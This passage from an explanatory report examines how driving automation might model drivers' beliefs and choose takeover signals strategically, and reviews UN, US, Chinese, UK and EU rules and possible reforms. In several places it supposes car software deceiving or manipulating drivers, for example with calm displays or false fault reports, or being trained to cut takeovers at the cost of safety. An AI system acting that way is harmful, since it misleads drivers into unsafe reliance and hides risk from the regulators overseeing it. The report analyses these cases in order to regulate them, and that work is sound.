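Participants should include kinds of drivers missing from the data used to build the driver model. For example, Correa-Jullian's participants were aged 19 to 39, and software fitted to them might misjudge a 70-year-old. Other useful groups are people who have just switched from another make of car, and drivers who trust the car but take over whenever a road looks dangerous. Testers should also explain the driver model to some participants. If the signals stop working once people understand how the car chooses them, the system depends on drivers not knowing how it works.

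The driver model should fail the test if drivers' beliefs are less accurate with it on, even if they take over faster. A pass would still leave a lot of uncertainty about rare failures. If all 60 drivers in a group responded safely to the silent failure, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 5 per cent of drivers would respond unsafely. Further evidence would have to come from simulated drivers and monitored road use.

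### How fewer takeovers can hide more risk

Liang and colleagues assessed takeovers by drivers' reaction times, their own ratings, and objective measures of how well they drove. A test of strategic automation also has to count the takeovers that should have happened but didn't. Four outcomes matter most:

- **Missed necessary takeovers:** the driver leaves the car in control when it can't cope.
- **Needless takeovers:** the driver takes over when the car would have coped.
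- **False beliefs:** the driver is wrong about who is in control or what the car can handle.
- **Control quality:** how safely the driver brakes, steers and checks for traffic after taking over.

In a simulator, testers can find out whether a takeover was necessary by returning to the moment just before it and letting the car continue alone. On the road, they can only estimate this by reconstructing the scene from recorded data.

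The numbers in the next table are invented. They show what might happen if, in each of three weeks, drivers met 1,000 roadworks and the car needed help at 100 of them.

| Invented example | Week 1 | Week 6 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All takeovers | 300 | 180 | 100 |
| Needless takeovers | 205 | 95 | 30 |
| Necessary takeovers made | 95 | 85 | 70 |
| Necessary takeovers missed | 5 | 15 | 30 |
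| Necessary takeovers made but poorly controlled | 10 | 13 | 21 |
| Answers that overestimate the car | 20% | 35% | 55% |

Drivers miss six times as many necessary takeovers in week 12 as in week 1, and they handle more of the others badly. A company could still present the results as progress, because takeovers fall by two-thirds and the share that are necessary rises from 32 to 70 per cent.

A single overall score can hide this as well. In the payoff example, each takeover is a loss of 5 and a crash is a loss of 100. If 40 per cent of missed necessary takeovers lead to a crash, and no completed takeover does, expected crashes rise from 2 in week 1 to 12 in week 12. The total loss is still 1,700 in both weeks, because 200 fewer takeovers offset the extra crashes. In week 6 the total loss is only 1,500, so the system seems to be improving even though expected crashes have already risen to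 6.

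## What do current rules require, and what do they miss?

Vehicle rules mostly set the latest time at which a car can warn the driver, and require it to stop safely if the driver ignores the warning. They set few requirements for how software chooses its warnings, so a car that chose them by predicting the driver's beliefs could comply with most of the rules. The United Nations rules of June 2026 come closest to covering such a car, because they require the manufacturer to argue with evidence that its system is safe. But they apply only to Level 3 and above, and the fatal crashes described earlier involved partial automation, which is below Level 3.

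### The June 2026 rules and their legal status

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, they contain the same technical requirements but take different legal routes.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes such regulations as non-binding templates that each country can choose whether to adopt. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, which the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. Under that agreement, authorities approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale and recognise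 one another's approvals.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) opened a six-month objection period on 30 July 2026. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object.

Both instruments rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The manufacturer must show, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must also monitor the cars after sale and report serious events. Japan's representative told the World Forum that the drafts depend on these elements more than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments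 introduced* (2026).

A safety case could cover a model of the driver's beliefs, since the rules include the interaction between the car and its user. An assessor could ask for evidence that the model makes handovers safer. But the manufacturer drafts the safety case, and an assessor who doesn't know that the car predicts the driver's beliefs may never ask. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote would help a little. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would make manufacturers document the scope and limits of each simulation tool. They would then have to state when a tool simulates only one kind of driver.

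### Who counts as ready to drive

The rules distinguish features that need a fallback user from features that don't. According to AUTOCRYPT, a car with the first kind must check that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control, partly to prevent mode confusion. If the user is unavailable or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state.

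The rules call the handover a deactivation procedure, which either the car or the user can start. The user counts as ready if they are "suitably engaged". Judging by the changes that several countries have since requested, the adopted text bases this on whether the user is touching the steering wheel and looking at the area relevant to driving.

Checking a driver's hands and eyes is reasonable, but it doesn't show what the driver thinks is happening. Two drivers in the Gothenburg experiment responded to a takeover request by adjusting their grip, because they thought it was a warning about their hands. If the car had treated their grip as a sign of readiness, it could have returned the steering to people who thought the car was still driving.

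In a list of problems summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK says it is unclear how an assessor should check the information that manufacturers must give users. According to another British paper, some requirements have no matching assessment.

Cars must also carry a data storage system that records events relevant to safety. A drafting proposal from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require visual images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The working party adopted a revised version later that month. Seven seconds would cover the end of a handover but often not its beginning. In the San Antonio crash, for example, the last alert came eight seconds before impact. National law determines who may read the data, according to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary of legal roles.

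### The October 2026 proposals

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, want to rewrite much of the deactivation procedure. They submitted seven papers to the UN working group on automated driving, which met in Sydney from 6 to 9 October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the papers, which would make these changes:

- The car keeps safe control until the procedure is complete, and gives up control gradually as the user takes it.
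- The car may increase its control again, or retake it fully, if the vehicle isn't being controlled safely.
- If the user isn't suitably engaged when the time runs out, the car ends the procedure and brings itself to a safe state. If the user had started the procedure, the car may simply carry on driving.
- The car promptly tells the user that the procedure has ended, and why.
- A user counts as suitably engaged only if they are in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. Contact with the wheel is no longer required, and they may look at several relevant areas, such as the mirrors.
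- Films and other activities that the car allowed only because it was driving stop when the procedure starts.

The evidence on takeovers supports some of this. Drivers in the Iowa simulator steered less steadily than usual for up to 30 seconds after taking control, so an instant transfer gives them full control when their steering is least steady. Telling people why a handover has ended should also prevent some mode confusion. The evidence for gradual transfer is weaker. Shehmar and colleagues tested their adaptive transition only on simulated drivers, and shared control in Zhou's experiment improved only one of three safety measures.

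Letting the car retake control is the most contentious change. Suppose a driver at the cones swerves to avoid a worker whom the sensors have missed. The software detects an abrupt movement towards the next lane and may classify it as unsafe. If it holds half the steering authority and steers straight on, a swerve that should move the car two metres moves it about one. But a driver who has just looked up from a film may swerve for no good reason, in which case the car's intervention would prevent a crash. The proposal would be easier to defend if the driver could always end the intervention with a firm, deliberate input. The summaries don't mention such an input, although they say the car must respond to a user's request to deactivate.

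Another paper would clarify that advance notice to prepare for a handover does not start the deactivation procedure. That is sensible, because drivers who got staged warnings in earlier studies often waited until the last stage before acting. But the proposed duties to use several kinds of signal and make them more insistent apply once the procedure has begun. Manufacturers would therefore have the most freedom to choose what to convey, when and to whom during advance notice, which is also when software could most easily use a model of the driver's beliefs.

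None of these changes has been adopted. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group will next meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its agenda includes user safety and transitions from automated driving to driver assistance. Anything the group agrees on would then need approval from its parent working party and the World Forum.

### Timing rules at Level 3 and Level 2

The two older UN regulations, No. 157 and No. 171, give exact times.

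| | No. 157 (Level 3) | No. 171 (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for driving | The system, until the driver takes over | The driver, always |
| Hands off the wheel | Allowed | Warning after 5 s, or up to 10 s if the driver's eyes are on the road |
| Eyes off the road | Allowed | Warning after 5 s |
| Driver seems unavailable | Warning at once, takeover request within 15 s | Increasingly insistent warnings |
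| Driver leaves the seat | Takeover request after 1 s | The driver must supervise throughout |
| Request ignored | More insistent within 4 s; stop begins no earlier than 10 s after the request, barring a severe failure | Car stops itself after the full sequence of warnings |

Under UN Regulation No. 157, the car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, have each shown in the past 30 seconds that the driver is available. If a driver falls asleep just after giving both signs, the rule allows up to 30 seconds to pass before the warning and another 15 before the takeover request, and the car then waits at least ten more before it begins to stop. At 108 km/h, the car would cover 1,650 metres in those 55 seconds. That is acceptable only because the car can drive itself in the meantime. A Level 2 car can't be relied on to do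 that, so its time limits are much shorter.

No. 157 rules out some strategic behaviour. The car must request a takeover as soon as it detects an unplanned problem, so it cannot withhold the request on the grounds that the driver might react badly or that the manufacturer wants fewer takeovers. But the timing rules do not limit unnecessary requests or prevent the car from first tapping its brakes to make the driver suspicious.

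No. 171 regulates the content of a car's messages more strictly than their strategic use. A calm display meant to hide a limit would seem to conflict with its requirement that messages help drivers understand the system, but a car that gave a true warning only to drivers who seemed overconfident might comply. The regulation's introduction, published on EUR-Lex, recognises overreliance as a potential safety risk and links it to how good the system is. To address this risk, the rules require the system to monitor drivers' hands and eyes, which overreliance affects only indirectly.

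In January 2026, the UN working party endorsed rules that will soon let Level 2 cars begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers will be able to take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) calls the technology risky. The driver remains responsible but will have to predict the car's decisions as well as check its steering, so false beliefs about what the car will do matter more.

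### The United States

The United States has no federal performance standard for partial automation. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against existing safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it suspects a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. A strategic system that misled drivers could be such a defect, but NHTSA would normally find out only after the cars were on the road.

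Crash reports are the main source of that information. NHTSA requires companies to report the more serious crashes involving Level 2 or automated vehicles within five calendar days of learning of them. Companies must report other crashes involving automated vehicles monthly. In March, NHTSA (2026) sought comments on extending the scheme with simpler reporting, which it said would focus on information critical to safety.

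The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) wants reports on automated vehicles to state whether the car issued a takeover request or began stopping by itself. It also wants companies to disclose how far people drive with the automation on. This information would show more about failed handovers, but not why the software chose a particular signal. An investigator might learn that a driver was warned late, but not that the car had predicted the driver would ignore an earlier warning.

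The NTSB has pressed for more, but its recommendations are not legally binding, including those it made on driver monitoring and speed settings after the BlueCruise crashes. Nine years after the NTSB asked for data on distance driven with automation, Consumer Reports was still asking for similar data.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 could eventually fill part of the gap. NHTSA explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, or explain in writing why it can't. Consumer Reports argues that if the United States used the safety-case approach, someone independent would have to check the manufacturer's claims, because otherwise the manufacturer alone would decide whether its system was safe enough.

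NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a docket on 31 July 2026 and plans to take comments for a year. The 15 proposed topics include safety cases, roadworks and the user interface. Voluntary guidance could describe good practice for driver models sooner than a binding standard, but it would cover automated driving systems, not Level 2 cars, which the driver must supervise constantly.

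### China and the United Kingdom

China has issued a national standard, GB 44721-2026, with safety requirements for Levels 3 and 4. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative told the UN working party that the country's regulation builds on the draft global rules and adds more detailed provisions. In Chinese terminology, a Level 3 fallback user must be able to recognise an evident vehicle failure as well as a takeover request. Someone watching a film can be expected to notice a burst tyre, but can't be expected to notice that the software has misread a lane marking.

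In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which China calls "combined driver assistance". The standard is planned to apply to new models from 2027 and would require cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. As under the UN rules, this monitoring would detect a driver who has stopped supervising, whether or not the car's own signals had encouraged this. Earlier in 2025, the ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what these systems can do and tightened control over remote software updates.

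Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car is generally protected from prosecution for the way it drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer, is responsible for the car's behaviour and can lose its authorisation. The full authorisation scheme has not started, according to *Automated Driving Roles*. In *UN automated driving regulation*, the British law firm Shoosmiths expects international standards to shape the technical requirements, while the Act keeps regulatory control in Britain.

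Because responsibility moves at the handover, a company has the incentive described earlier to hand over just before a difficult bend. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, set conditions that limit this. According to the contents of the report published by the Scottish Law Commission, a takeover request has to be a clear signal that reaches several senses, and the user needs enough time to become aware of the situation. These conditions would prevent a last-second handover but not an early, unnecessary one, which could still shift responsibility to the driver.

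The Act also creates incident inspectors who look for the causes of safety failures without assigning blame. They would be well placed to examine a system that influenced its driver, if the car had recorded how the system chose its signals.

### Names and advertising

Several jurisdictions restrict how companies may name or market partial automation. A California law in force since 2023 bars manufacturers and dealers from naming or marketing a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car can drive itself. Britain's Act makes similar marketing an offence if the vehicle has not been authorised as self-driving.

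In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading. The department gave Tesla time to comply before it would suspend the company's licence to sell cars for 30 days. In February 2026, it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so it did not suspend the licence. The case took more than three years from the original complaint, and during that time drivers kept forming expectations based on the old names.

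Naming rules address what a driver believes before the first drive. They are fairly easy to enforce because anyone can read an advertisement. But banning a word leaves tone and images unregulated, and these also differed between the two sets of materials in the AAA experiment. The rules also don't obviously cover a signal that one driver receives on one stretch of road, because there is no advertisement for a regulator to read.

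### Does the EU's ban on manipulation apply?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains a ban that seems to fit this problem. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. To be covered, the technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025.

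At the cones, a true warning helps the driver decide, so it falls outside the ban. A false report of a camera fault that prompts a safe takeover is deceptive but probably wouldn't cause significant harm. If the car had a 40 per cent chance of failing and its software chose a calm display to stop the driver from taking over, that display could meet every condition of the ban. The manufacturer need not have intended to distort the driver's behaviour, because the ban also covers techniques that have that effect.

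However, the ban may not apply to most car software. Under Article 2 of the Act as adopted in 2024, only a few articles apply to high-risk AI systems in products covered by certain older laws, including the EU's vehicle approval rules. Article 5, which contains the ban, isn't one of them. Software that manages takeovers is plausibly a safety component of a car that needs outside approval, which would make it high-risk and therefore exempt from the ban.

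Under the Act, the European Commission must instead take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Those requirements include record-keeping, transparency and human oversight, but the ban on manipulation is in a different chapter. So the software with the most influence over takeovers may escape the ban, while an entertainment assistant in the same car could be subject to it because it isn't a safety component. A manufacturer reading the text literally would have a strong case that the ban doesn't cover its takeover software, although a court might decide that the legislators can't have meant to permit dangerous manipulation in cars.

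The EU could close this gap by adding a clause on deceptive signals to its vehicle approval framework. It already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), and Inside Global Tech expects it to add Regulation No. 185 to the framework.

### Disclosing the driver model

The easiest reform would be to require manufacturers to disclose to regulators any software that estimates what a driver believes. The safety case could state what the software estimates, which signals depend on the estimate, and what evidence shows that drivers end up better informed. This would at least prompt assessors to examine those points.

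A car could learn to exploit drivers' beliefs without having any identifiable part that represents them, and its manufacturer might then say that it has no model of those beliefs. This could happen if engineers trained an end-to-end system to manage takeovers as well as driving. In these systems, which Japan has asked the UN group to consider, a single AI model handles the whole driving task and it is hard to see how it reaches a decision. The duty should therefore depend on behaviour. If a car's signals change when only the driver's history changes, the manufacturer should have to explain why.

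In Liu's virtual-reality experiment, a warning that a display might be deceptive lowered trust even in a display that was always truthful. That is an argument against giving drivers vague notices such as "this car may adapt its messages to you". A specific notice, for example that the car gives earlier warnings to people who rarely take over, would be more useful, though many owners may not read it.

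### Logging what the software expected

A log would let investigators check a manufacturer's account. In the earlier example of planning around trust, a short record could hold the car's estimate of the driver's trust, its predicted chance of a takeover with and without the warning, its estimated chance of handling the situation itself, and the signal it chose. After a crash, investigators could tell whether the software had misjudged the road or the driver, or had judged both correctly but chosen a poor signal.

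The log would also have to cover warnings that the software evaluated but did not issue. If records start only when the car issues a request or hits something, they will omit every case where a display kept a driver calm and nothing happened. Regulators need those cases to estimate how often drivers miss takeovers they should have made. The European Commission has proposed adding measures of near misses and risky behaviour to the UN reporting rules. Its research found that following distance and time to collision distinguish crashes from normal driving fairly well, but neither measure would show what the driver believed.

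Privacy is the strongest objection to recording a car's estimate of its driver. A record that the car rated its driver overconfident would interest insurers, employers and lawyers, and it might be wrong, as the monitoring software was in both Ford crashes. A manufacturer could also use the record to blame the driver. Limiting access to safety investigators would reduce these risks, but the UN rules leave access to national law, so protection would vary by country. Even so, the car would already be making and acting on the estimate, and it is hard to justify letting only the manufacturer see it.

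### Approving updates

An update can change what a signal means without changing how it looks or sounds. One example is the earlier car, which can't handle 30 of every 100 roadworks and has a 4.5 per cent chance of failing when it stays silent.

Suppose drivers complain about false alarms, and an update makes the software request takeovers less often. It now makes requests at 70 per cent of the difficult roadworks instead of 90, and at 2 per cent of the easy ones instead of 10. Requests fall from 34 to about 22 per 100 roadworks, and nearly all of them are justified. But the car now makes no request at nine difficult roadworks instead of three, and the chance that roadworks are difficult when it makes no request rises to 11.6 per cent. A driver who takes over when that chance exceeds 5 per cent should no longer rely on the car's requests, but has no way of knowing this.

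Requiring approval for every update would catch such changes but delay urgent safety fixes. It would also be unworkable for software that keeps learning on the road. The Netherlands has suggested to a UN group that regulators audit how a company manages its AI, including how it controls changes, instead of approving each new version of a model. That would suit routine improvements to steering. For takeover signals, regulators could require new approval only if an update changed how often requests were justified or how often a failure followed when the system made no request. The manufacturer would have to measure both rates, which it should already be doing.

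### Outright limits

Banning cars from modeling drivers' beliefs at all would be a simple rule to state, and it would prevent the worst kinds of manipulation. But it would also stop a car from giving a plainer explanation to a driver who had recently had several false alarms. The boundary would be hard to draw, because existing rules require cars to estimate drivers' attention, and that estimate can easily become an estimate of how much they trust the car. There is no evidence that production cars manipulate their drivers, so such a broad ban would be premature.

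A ban on false signals is easier to justify. A car should not convey, in words or on a display, anything that its own software rates as false. An investigator with a log could check this, for example by comparing a reported camera fault with the camera's recorded status. The main objection, that a lie might save a life in an emergency, is weak for the reasons given earlier. Brake taps and steering movements are harder to judge because they have no literal content, so a regulator would have to rely on tests of what drivers conclude from them.

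Regulators could also ban manufacturers from training takeover software to reduce the number of takeovers as a goal in itself. To enforce the ban, an auditor would have to inspect the training objective, which companies guard closely, and a company could still reduce takeovers by rewarding "smoothness" or "uninterrupted journeys". It would work better to have auditors ask manufacturers whether they train for fewer takeovers than to make the practice an offence.

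Logging and a ban on false signals seem the best of these options to start with. Neither requires a regulator to decide how much influence is acceptable, and each makes the other easier to enforce. Both should apply to Level 2 as well as Level 3, because a partially automated car may never request a takeover, leaving its driver to rely only on the car's other signals and the road.
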